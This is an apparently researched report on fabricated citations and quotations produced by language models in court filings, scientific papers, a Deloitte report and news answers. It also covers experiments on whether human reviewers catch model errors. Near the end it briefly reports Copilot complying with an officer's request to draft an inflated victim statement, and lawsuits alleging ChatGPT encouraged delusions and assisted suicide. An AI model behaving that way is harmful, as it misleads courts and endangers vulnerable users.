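Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, started a database of court decisions about hallucinated material in April 2025 to find out whether the problem was real and how large it was. By November 2026 it held 2,334 cases, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Charlotin finds cases through referrals and targeted searches, and uses software to extract and label the details. His coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get.

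Charlotin's database normally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. An accusation from the other side is not enough, although Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the alleged use of AI. In one Kansas case, the court did not settle whether the brief contained hallucinations, but Charlotin's checking software found at least two. The database omits invented cases that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer withdrew before a judge wrote about them.

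Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. The same is true of the barrister Matthew Lee's British collection, which reached 100 entries in October 2026. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) provisionally attributes 64% of entries to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers and law firms. The rest are mixed or unclear. Lee's collection includes suspected and disputed errors, so its threshold is lower than Charlotin's.

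These shares suggest that in most recorded cases no professional checked the text before it reached the judge. The cases involving lawyers are therefore more relevant to judging rules that rely on professional review. The shares don't show that lawyers are more careful, because nobody knows how many people in each group use AI.

Some of the errors in court filings are hard to excuse. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had learned that one of his filings cited an invented precedent. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that he promised it would not happen again, then cited more non-existent cases at the end of the next sentence. In England, a barrister in a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies based an argument on a ruling that an AI tool had made up.

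The English case comes from a third count, by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which searched published judgments and shared the results with the *Guardian*. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. The Bureau's count covers different faults from Lee's, over a shorter period and a smaller area, so the two totals don't conflict.

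### Whether the number of cases is falling

Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He attributes the fall largely to better models and tools, and he considers hallucinations in filings mostly a technical issue that developers can partly fix. This is plausible, because a link-checking tool nearly eliminated dead links for the stronger models in an experiment by Rao and colleagues.

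The recent figures are probably too low, however. In May 2026 Charlotin told Scientific American that the number of decisions had levelled off at about 350 to 400 a quarter. The counts for the first two quarters of the year are now well above that, presumably because he has since found more decisions from those months.

The total for earlier years has also grown. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave it as 712 on 29 December 2025. Subtracting this year's 1,390 cases from 2,334 leaves 944 from before 2026, so Charlotin has since added about 230 older decisions, an increase of about a third. If the count for the third quarter of 2026 grew by the same proportion, it would reach about 500 and there would be no fall. It may well grow by less, since late additions had already had almost two months to arrive. The figures are consistent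 with either a modest decline or a plateau.

If the decline is real, better models are only one possible cause. Lawyers may check more carefully after seeing colleagues fined, and judges may have stopped writing about a familiar error. Rulings also come some time after filings, so decisions from the summer partly reflect the models and habits lawyers had in the spring.

Charlotin concludes that hallucinations are not a major problem for the courts: "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." Courts around the world handle millions of cases a year, and a few hundred rulings a quarter are a tiny share of them. But most filings in those cases involve no AI, and nobody has checked every citation in the ones that do. The error rate that matters to a judge is the share of AI-assisted filings that cite a false authority, which can't be calculated from the database. Lee is more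 concerned. In February 2025, Lee knew of only two or three British cases and expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now, but admits to having been wrong.

### From invented cases to false quotations

In February 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Better tools may explain this. A model that can search a legal database should be less likely to invent a case, but it can still misquote or misinterpret a real one.

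In the older data, misrepresented precedents and false quotations appear more often with invented cases than without them. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) reports that invented citations were the most common type of error in incidents recorded up to mid-December 2025, followed by misrepresented precedents and false quotations. In late January 2026, Charlotin's database listed 47 decisions dated 12 to 23 January. Of these, 44 involved at least one invented case, and 23 involved a false quotation or a misrepresented source. Only three of those 23 had no invented case. A shift towards the subtler faults since then may be real, but it could also mean that judges have started looking for more than missing cases.

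Subtler errors take longer to check because someone has to read the judgment. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false statements of law in the brief. Anyone who then checked only the quotations would have found nothing wrong. The errors that harm a client most may never be recorded in a database. Hicks points out that AI tools also produce arguments that quietly damage the client's position, and an opponent has no reason to complain about those.

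Checking against a trusted product is not always enough either. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a lawyer's declaration cited a non-existent Wisconsin case that had come from Bloomberg Law, a commercial research service. The court accepted that the mistake was inadvertent and declined to impose sanctions.

### Two counts of invented references in science

Scientific papers are a better place to measure hallucination than court filings, because researchers can check millions of references with software. Two large studies in 2026 did this and got very different totals.

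In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimated that papers in four collections contained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025. Maxim Topaz and colleagues reported in a letter to *The Lancet* that they had found 4,046 fabricated references over more than three years. Each study examined about 2.5 million papers.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
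| Papers | Preprints from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and journal papers from PubMed Central | Journal papers from PubMed Central |
| References checked | 111 million | 97.1 million of 125.6 million |
| What the total measures | Rise in untraceable titles above the level before language models | Individual references that failed every check |
| Period | 2025, partly projected | January 2023 to February 2026 |
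| Result | 146,932 | 4,046 |

The larger range of papers explains little of the difference. In PubMed Central, the collection of biomedical papers that both studies used, Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 hallucinated references in August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz and colleagues found there in the whole period. The rates per paper differ roughly 27-fold. The PubMed Central papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample had about 51 references each, and an estimated 0.27% of references were hallucinated by August 2025, or about 1,400 per 10,000 papers. Topaz and colleagues found 51 hallucinated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of that year.

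The main reason is probably the choice of references to check. Topaz and colleagues kept only those with a PubMed identifier, a number the US National Library of Medicine gives to each paper it indexes. This excluded 23% of the references, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). Their software looked up each remaining reference's identifier and compared the paper it belonged to with the one cited. It then searched four databases for any title that did not match, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026).

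But a paper that does not exist has no PubMed identifier, so an invented reference could enter the count only if it carried a made-up identifier or another paper's. Most invented references may therefore have been among the 23% that the study left out. If nearly all of them were, about 1.2% of the excluded references (0.27 divided by 0.23) would have to be false to match Zhao and colleagues' rate, which is quite believable.

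Topaz and colleagues also designed their filters to avoid accusing honest authors. In a sample they checked, 91% of the references that the system flagged as fabricated were fabricated. They did not measure how many fabricated references the system missed, a limitation that Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes. Their total is best read as a minimum.

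Zhao and colleagues' method has the opposite weakness. They searched for each title in large databases and then in Google Scholar. Some titles are untraceable for innocent reasons, such as a typing error or an obscure journal, so they measured how common this was before people used language models and counted only the increase. If the share of untraceable references rose from 1.0% to 1.3%, they would attribute 0.3% of references to hallucination. They don't have to decide whether a particular reference is false, but their estimate includes references that are untraceable because of other changes since 2022, such as a growing habit of citing sources that the databases don't cover.

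Some evidence suggests that language models caused most of the increase. The share of untraceable references was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose, with larger rises in fields where the writing showed more signs of AI use. Zhao and colleagues count only references whose titles don't exist, so they miss real titles with invented authors. Their figure is also less exact than it looks, because their data end in August 2025 and they assumed that the trend continued to December. The real number for 2025 is probably much closer to theirs than to the few thousand that Topaz and colleagues could confirm, but "somewhere above 100,000" would better reflect the uncertainty.

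Both studies found that fabricated references are becoming more common. In Topaz and colleagues' data, the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026. They used the same method throughout, so the trend is more reliable than the shares themselves. Papers take months to appear, and neither study covers text written with the models of late 2026.

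Neither study can prove that a language model invented any particular reference. Topaz and colleagues found signs of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, though these may use language models too. One pair of authors appeared on 11 papers in the same surgical journal, and those papers contained 15 fabricated references in total.

### What journals let through

Journals tell authors to check what a model has written, and then have editors and other scientists read the paper. Zhao and colleagues tested how well this works for references by comparing 2,241 biology preprints that had untraceable references with their published versions. The journal versions still contained 85.3% of the hallucinated citations.

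That figure covers only preprints that a journal later published. It excludes papers that editors rejected because of their references, so journals as a whole may stop more than 15%. But some of the corrections may have come from authors who noticed the problem themselves.

An estimated 78.8% of non-existent citations in preprints submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who screen papers without reviewing them in depth and were not looking for invented references. The papers they rejected had non-existent citations at about 4.5 times the rate of those they accepted, probably because papers with invented references tend to have other faults.

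Even specialists in language models miss non-existent references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from 2024 and 2025 at three leading conferences on language processing and found nearly 300 with at least one such reference. Half of these papers were from EMNLP 2025. At ACL 2026, another conference in the field, organisers ran a dedicated check and found citations to non-existent work in the final versions of more than 100 accepted papers. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) cites this among the evidence that the problem has become widespread.

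Peer reviewers concentrate on a paper's methods and argument, and few look up every reference. Earlier research found errors in about a quarter of references in medical journals, so checking was not routine before language models either. The 85.3% figure is therefore good evidence that ordinary peer review doesn't remove invented references, but weaker evidence about how well reviewers can catch them when asked to check each one.

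Publishers also rarely correct published papers that contain fabricated references. When Topaz and colleagues did their audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the affected papers, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Former medical journal editors Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara argue that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, because its authors accepted responsibility for the whole text. Topaz would retract only where the false references are central to the conclusions. He considers many of the rest honest mistakes by people who didn't verify a tool's output.

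Topaz's position is fairer to a paper with sound data and one bad reference in its introduction. About 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, but a 2025 paper on a urological surgery technique had 18 out of 30. Each of the 18 was on the paper's narrow topic and credited to real urologists. Review articles, which doctors use to decide on treatment, had a fabrication rate 57% higher than other papers.

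### When the detector makes the mistake

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) re-examined 50 survey papers about language models and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. Early in 2026 a researcher had announced that 17% of the citations in the same papers could not be traced, but he withdrew that figure in November.

The first audit extracted references from PDF files, which often lose the spaces between words. When the space after a paper's identifier disappeared, the software joined the identifier to the text that followed, looked up the combined string and found nothing. It also mistook fragments of tables for references. It extracted no references from 16 of the 50 papers, but the audit still described its results as covering "50 papers".

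Of the 939 citations that the first audit classed as phantoms, 652 were real works, correctly cited, and 208 did not match any reference in the papers. The rest were minor errors, sources such as web pages, or real works that needed a manual search. None of the 939 was a fabrication. The audit missed all 13 fabricated references, nine of which were in papers that the software had failed to read.

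For the second audit, İlter read the references from the authors' source files, treated a failed search as "not checked" instead of "not found", and went through the 326 doubtful references one by one. An AI assistant helped prepare these verdicts, and no second person checked them independently. The estimate is still far more credible, because anyone who doubts it can examine each of the 13.

The same extraction errors would distort Zhao and colleagues' estimate much less, because the researchers subtract a baseline that includes any fault recurring every year, such as one that makes 5% of references untraceable. They also read most of the arXiv references from source files. Their rate for arXiv in August 2025 was 0.39%, which is higher than İlter's, whose 95% confidence interval runs from 0.08% to 0.25%. The two results do not seriously conflict, because İlter looked at only one kind of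 paper and 11 of the 13 fabrications were in two papers, so a different 50 papers could have given quite a different rate.

Most of the fabrications combined parts of real publications. One used the name of a real system, REPE, with a new title, the wrong authors and a different conference. Two included the correct identifier of the paper they distorted, so a reviewer who clicked the link would have reached a real paper on the right subject and would have had to compare the authors and title to notice the error.

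Reference-checking tools available to journals and authors also raise many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 references they had checked by hand, 71 sound and 33 with some problem. The most sensitive tool, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 problems but also flagged 36 of the sound references. The next most sensitive tool flagged 34 sound references. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 but missed 15 problems. If a tool wrongly flags half the references in a paper with 50 sound ones, a reviewer has 25 false alarms to clear. That is less work than checking all 50, but an editor who rejected papers based only on the tool's flags would mostly punish careful authors.

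Checking suspect references by hand can greatly reduce the count. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of research on computing education, began with 464 suspect references and confirmed 30 as hallucinated. Without this step, a published count mostly reflects how the software flags references rather than how many are hallucinated.

### A consultancy report and the news

In 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report by the consultancy Deloitte, for which it had paid about 440,000 Australian dollars. The report assessed the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who fail to meet their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited colleagues with works they had never written. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

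Deloitte issued a corrected version of the report that October, removing 14 of the 141 references and disclosing that the team had used a GPT-4o model. It also agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. The department said the substance of the report and its recommendations had not changed.

Deloitte's staff and the department both had the chance to check the text, but an outside academic found the errors because he knew the field. One report is weak evidence of how common such errors are in consultancy. Most consultants' reports are confidential, so outside academics never see them.

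Similar errors have appeared in books and journalism. *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects public debate, contained more than half a dozen quotations that AI had fabricated or misattributed, as its author acknowledged in May 2026.

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries marked about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. The answers came from the versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity that consumers used in mid-2025. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers.

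The 45% figure covers sourcing problems as well as false answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included missing references and claims credited to a broadcaster that had not made them. Major accuracy problems affected 20%. In one example, ChatGPT named Pope Francis as the current pope after his death. This error reflected out-of-date knowledge more than invention, since the answer had been right a few months earlier.

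The broadcasters chose the questions, so the study is closer to expert grading than to a record of what readers encounter. They also have an interest in the result, because the assistants compete with their websites. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, far more than the other assistants, and it has gone through several versions since. The percentages are too old to describe the assistants of late 2026. The journalists' distinction between sourcing and accuracy is still useful, because a reader who trusts an answer only because it names the BBC needs both to be right.

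### Why false citations dominate the record

Almost all the errors in these records are false citations or quotations, partly because models invent them and partly because outsiders can use public indexes to prove them false. Zhao and colleagues point out that such errors should almost never occur in careful work, so even a few stand out.

In court, an opposing lawyer also has a motive to expose a false authority, the judge has to read the argument anyway, and the ruling is usually public. None of this applies to a benefits letter. If Ms Dunn appealed, a tribunal would probably notice the wrong savings limit, but it would record this as an official's mistake about the rules and need not mention a language model. If she complained that her employer had learned of her depression, the office would probably log a breach of confidentiality by a member of staff.

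The categories researchers use also affect what they find. The January 2026 entries in Charlotin's database classify errors as fabricated, falsely quoted, misrepresented or outdated, so a biased or callous argument would not fit any category. The "outdated" category comes closest to a gap in subject knowledge. It applied to two of the 47 decisions, both of which involved case law that a court had since overturned.

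Researchers can detect bias in real use when they have enough cases to compare. Zhao and colleagues examined invented references that named identifiable researchers. Compared with similar real references, the share with male names was 6.4 percentage points higher, and the named researchers had published 68.8% more papers. They describe the evidence on gender as suggestive. Nobody could have seen this pattern in a single paper, because one false reference crediting a well-known man looks like any other. Researchers could find it only because false citations are easy to collect, and no one has a similar collection of benefits letters.

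Moral failings by language models tend to be recorded when something else exposes the conversation. In an English case of grievous bodily harm, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for a victim statement that would achieve "the highest sentence" and make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way, but it did not change the offender's four-year sentence, according to Bot Mutiny. Every fact in such a statement could be true. The fault lies in the officer's request and the tool's compliance, which a reader of the finished statement would not see.

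Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida had done so in June, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on these allegations, and OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users.

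An organisation can keep a less one-sided record of its own. If Ms Dunn's office saved each draft with the letter it finally sent, and caseworkers noted why they made each change, the office would know how many drafts it had produced and what share needed correcting. The record would also include wrong local rules, harsh wording and misplaced medical details, which no public database collects. It would still omit errors the caseworkers overlooked, so someone would have to re-examine a sample of the letters sent unchanged.

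## Experiments on whether reviewers catch the errors

A shortcoming of models justifies human review only if reviewers correct it. Most invented references in biology preprints survived peer review, but journals seldom ask reviewers to look up every reference. Experiments with known errors are a fairer test.

### Automation bias

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. It takes two forms: people follow a machine's wrong advice, or they overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. Ms Dunn's caseworker could approve the wrong savings limit in the draft, or fail to notice that an important fact is missing.

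Some reliance on a good tool is sensible, since nobody can check everything. How much checking is enough depends on what is at stake.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

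### Doctors with a language model

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects doctors from a language model's errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases. They could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. One group received sound recommendations. For the other group, the researchers put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

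The physicians given sound advice averaged about 85% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice averaged about 73%. The advice contained errors in only half of the second group's cases, so scores on those cases probably fell by about twice the average drop. The course may have helped, but it did not fully protect the physicians from being misled.

This trial had no group working without a model, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. A simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals did make that comparison. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were unaided.

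Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with GPT-4 or with only their usual resources. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored far higher than either group. Reviewers also do harm when they reject correct drafts, but experiments that plant errors in every draft would not detect this.

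Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring about wholesale copying. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared clinical notes by doctors with and without a chatbot's help. Software could hardly tell the two sets apart, so the doctors had evidently not just adopted the chatbot's text. However, the comparison doesn't measure how often they would have noticed a wrong assessment.

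### When research strengthens a wrong answer

Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, can make a careful check less useful. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four hard questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first answered on their own, then questioned GPT-3.5 and could change their answers. They knew the model was usually but not always right. For each person, the researchers chose three questions that the model answered correctly when asked directly and one that it got wrong.

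Conversations with the model raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, which was still below the 75% the model scored alone.

Participants ended up with the right answer to 72 (38%) of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong. In 20 of those cases, the model itself had changed its answer during the conversation. But judging from their overall score of 71%, participants also got about 100 questions wrong that the model had got right, so they lost more correct answers than they gained.

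A second experiment gave reviewers much better conditions. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. One group also received the model's suggestions about what to look up.

The group with these suggestions scored 73%, and the group without them scored 74%. After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answers even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. Ms Dunn's caseworker could make this mistake with the savings limit, which is a real rule from another region.

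A comparison group of ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the model's answers, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but reading the model's answer first may hold back the best reviewers while helping the weakest.

Both models are now old, and the questions were deliberately outside most participants' knowledge. A benefits caseworker checking a familiar rule should do better.

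### Whether a person and a model beat the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23).

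Combining people with AI produced better results than either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one of the experiments, people identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. At detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

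This pattern complicates the case for mandatory review. Models now outperform generalist physicians on difficult written cases, so requiring a doctor's approval may lower the average accuracy of diagnoses. But review could still be worthwhile if it prevents a few disasters, even if it adds some minor errors. Also, most of these experiments tested people choosing an answer with AI advice, which differs somewhat from approving a finished letter.

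The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before most people used language models. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update limited to generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself. The agents may also have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only 30 at each stage.

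Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this is only a correlation, and the 2024 analysis found no significant effect of dividing the work. In a benefits office, one way to divide it could be for software to check that every cited regulation exists while the caseworker decides whether it applies to the claimant.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. Only 10 of the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis included conditions where participants found out whether their answers were right. When participants received this feedback and the AI explained its advice, the human–AI combination tended to do better than both the human alone and the AI alone (g = 0.30), though the estimate is uncertain enough that there may be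 no benefit. With explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.31).

None of the experiments randomly varied the feedback, so feedback may not have caused the difference in results. If it did, many real reviewers are in the worse position, because they get little feedback. Ms Dunn's caseworker, for example, will probably hear about a mistaken refusal only if she appeals, and may never hear about a mistaken approval.

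### What a reviewer can see in one draft

**False statements** are the easiest to check against an outside source. In *Arbuckle v Tanner*, AI-generated court transcripts carried the name, registration number and signature of a real transcriber who had not produced them. According to Hopkins's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, the opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies and contacted the transcriber. Rereading the AI-generated transcripts more carefully would probably not have exposed the errors, because the transcripts looked genuine.

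*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that automation bias is stronger when AI output is harder to verify. A reviewer is therefore more likely to look up Regulation 14B than to read a 40-page judgment to see whether it supports the argument.

To catch errors caused by **gaps in subject knowledge**, a reviewer needs the missing knowledge. The same article reports that non-specialists and junior trainees are more likely to agree with wrong AI advice, which fits Dratsch's results. As models improve, fewer people will know enough to correct them on general medicine or law, though more people than that will still be able to supply local facts, such as the savings limit in Ms Dunn's region.

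**Social bias** is much harder to see in a single draft. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people in the US chose candidates for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to computer systems analyst. In each round, they had four minutes to pick three of five candidates. Four were equally qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unsuitable, so picking three qualified candidates meant favouring one group. The researchers invented the AI recommendations to control how biased they were.

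Without AI, participants favoured the White candidates for high-status jobs 49% of the time. When the recommendations moderately favoured White candidates, at rates based on real models, the rate rose to 75%. When they moderately favoured the other group, it fell to 25%. In both cases, the bias in participants' choices was not statistically significantly different from the bias in the recommendations. When the AI recommended every White candidate and nobody else, participants favoured White candidates 90% of the time.

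In some conditions, the advice still influenced participants who rated it as poor. Taking an unconscious bias test beforehand seemed to shift choices by about 13% towards candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but no direct comparison was statistically significant.

The participants were not necessarily careless. The candidates were equally good, so using the recommendation to break a tie did not give the imaginary employer a worse hire, and each person saw only two rounds of biased advice. Professional recruiters with more time might also do better. But the evenly matched candidates and the few rounds make the experiment realistic in one respect, because a reviewer who sees one reasonable choice at a time has little chance of noticing that the choices always favour the same group.

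Data from a real recruitment platform are more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters who searched a database themselves produced fairer lists by gender than AI matching did, and that more deliberation made the outcomes fairer. This is good evidence that people can choose fairly, but weaker evidence that they can correct a biased shortlist.

**Poor ethical reasoning** is hard to measure without an agreed answer, but some cases are clear. An office could put a confidential diagnosis into drafts addressed to employers and count how many reviewers remove it. Where competent people disagree, the office could have two caseworkers judge the same drafts independently. If they often disagree about whether a letter is fair, one caseworker's approval depends largely on who read the letter and is weak evidence that it is fair.

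### What happens when the model improves

Suppose a model drafts 1,000 letters, 50 of them faulty, and the reviewer catches 60% of the faulty ones. The reviewer stops 30 and lets 20 through. A better model then produces only 10 faulty letters in 1,000. The reviewer, who now rarely sees a mistake, checks less carefully and catches only 30%, stopping 3 faulty letters and letting 7 through.

The following table also includes a reviewer who stays alert. Its figures are based on an assumed six minutes of checking per letter, or 100 hours for all 1,000.

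| | Older model | Better model, relaxed reviewer | Better model, alert reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty letters | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Caught | 30 | 3 | 6 |
| Sent out | 20 | 7 | 4 |
| Hours of checking per fault caught | 3.3 | 33 | 17 |

Claimants are better off with the better model even if the reviewer becomes less careful, but the cost of each fault caught rises tenfold, from about 133 euros to 1,333 when review costs 40 euros an hour. That may be worth paying to prevent a wrongly refused allowance, but hardly to correct a misspelt street name. If the less careful reviewer also reads twice as fast, the cost is about 667 euros.

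The percentages are invented, but the assumption that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare has experimental support. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for tools. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Searching an image is different from reading a letter, but the result suggests that trials with errors in half the cases, such as Qazi's, may overstate how well reviewers catch errors when they are rare.

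Reviewers can also introduce errors, as Recchia's participants did. If the reviewer wrongly changes 1% of the correct letters, that adds about 10 faulty ones with either model. Review still reduces the number of faulty letters from 50 to about 30 with the older model, but raises it from 10 to about 17 with the better model and a relaxed reviewer. In the second case, review would reduce the number only if the reviewer spoiled fewer than 3 of the 990 correct letters.

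Growing volume can cancel out the benefit of a better model. If easier drafting leads the office to send 5,000 letters instead of 1,000, a fault rate of 1% produces 50 faulty letters. A reviewer who catches 30% of them lets 35 through, more than the 20 that went out under the older model. Checking all 5,000 letters at the same pace would take 500 hours. If the office hires nobody, the time per letter falls from six minutes to just over one.

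Ben Green, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, similarly says in Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) that people who oversee algorithms are "on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review. Hopkins adds that a tool that saves ten minutes of drafting may require fifteen minutes of checking by an experienced employee. The organisation may then report a productivity gain while its most skilled people do more work.

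### Designs for better review

Making reviewers decide before they see the model's output should protect their independence, and experiments give this some support. In 2024 Ujué Agudo and colleagues had people judge whether defendants were guilty, helped by a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. Participants were less accurate when they saw the wrong advice before making their own judgement than when they saw it afterwards. But Recchia's participants also answered first, and they still often adopted the model's errors. Deciding first also takes longer, because the caseworker has to study the file as if there were no draft. This may remove most of the saving that led the office to buy the model.

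In Recchia's first experiment, some participants read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning the model. They were no more accurate overall, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. For a benefits claim, the office could have the model draft both an approval and a refusal, so that the caseworker has to choose between them.

Warnings from other models look promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 AI-trained physicians on six cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained serious planted errors in three of the cases, a far higher rate than the model would produce by itself. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three models of other families. This group scored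 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This trial is one of the few to use a fairly recent model, and it suggests that reviewers do better when they are shown where to look. It cannot show whether the traffic light or the accuracy figure caused the improvement. The warnings would also fail wherever the other models made the same error, and a green light on a wrong answer might make a reviewer even less careful.

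How well checking against sources works depends on the quality of the sources and on what reviewers look up. Recchia's freelancers could search the whole internet and still did no better than the model, whereas the lawyers in *Arbuckle v Tanner* succeeded because they compared the document with an independent record of the same hearing. In Ms Dunn's case, the equivalent is to start from her address and find the rule for her region, instead of searching for the rule that the draft cites.

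There is much less experimental evidence on sampling, but its limits can be calculated. Suppose the office carefully reads a random 200 of the 1,000 letters and catches 90% of the faults in them. If 50 letters are faulty, about 10 will be in the sample, so the office stops 9 and sends out 41. Reading every letter and catching 60% would let through only 20. Sampling works better when the office can predict which letters are likely to be faulty, such as those about regions with unusual rules. It is also a good way to estimate the fault rate, which does not require catching every fault.

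Audits of totals can reveal bias that no individual reviewer could see. Suppose a model recommends refusing 36% of women and 30% of men. A caseworker who handles 20 claims from each group would expect about seven refusals of women and six of men, a difference too small to suggest bias. Across 1,000 claims from each group, the difference would be about 60 refusals, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The audit would give the office a reason to run a paired-prompt test, but it would not prove bias, since the women's claims might differ from the men's.

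An office can also test its own reviewers by planting errors. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage to see whether staff notice. If a caseworker catches 30 of 50 planted errors, the true rate at which they catch similar errors is probably between about 45% and 75%. The office can tell the caseworker straight away which errors got through, which provides the feedback that Berger and colleagues consider important. It has to make sure that no planted error reaches a claimant.

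### A corrected draft that nobody filed

Errors can get through even after a reviewer catches them. In *JMOR Properties v Artist Alley Townhomes*, a Florida lawyer told an appeal court that he had found invented authorities in an AI-generated draft, removed them and prepared a corrected version. According to Hopkins, the uncorrected draft reached the court instead.

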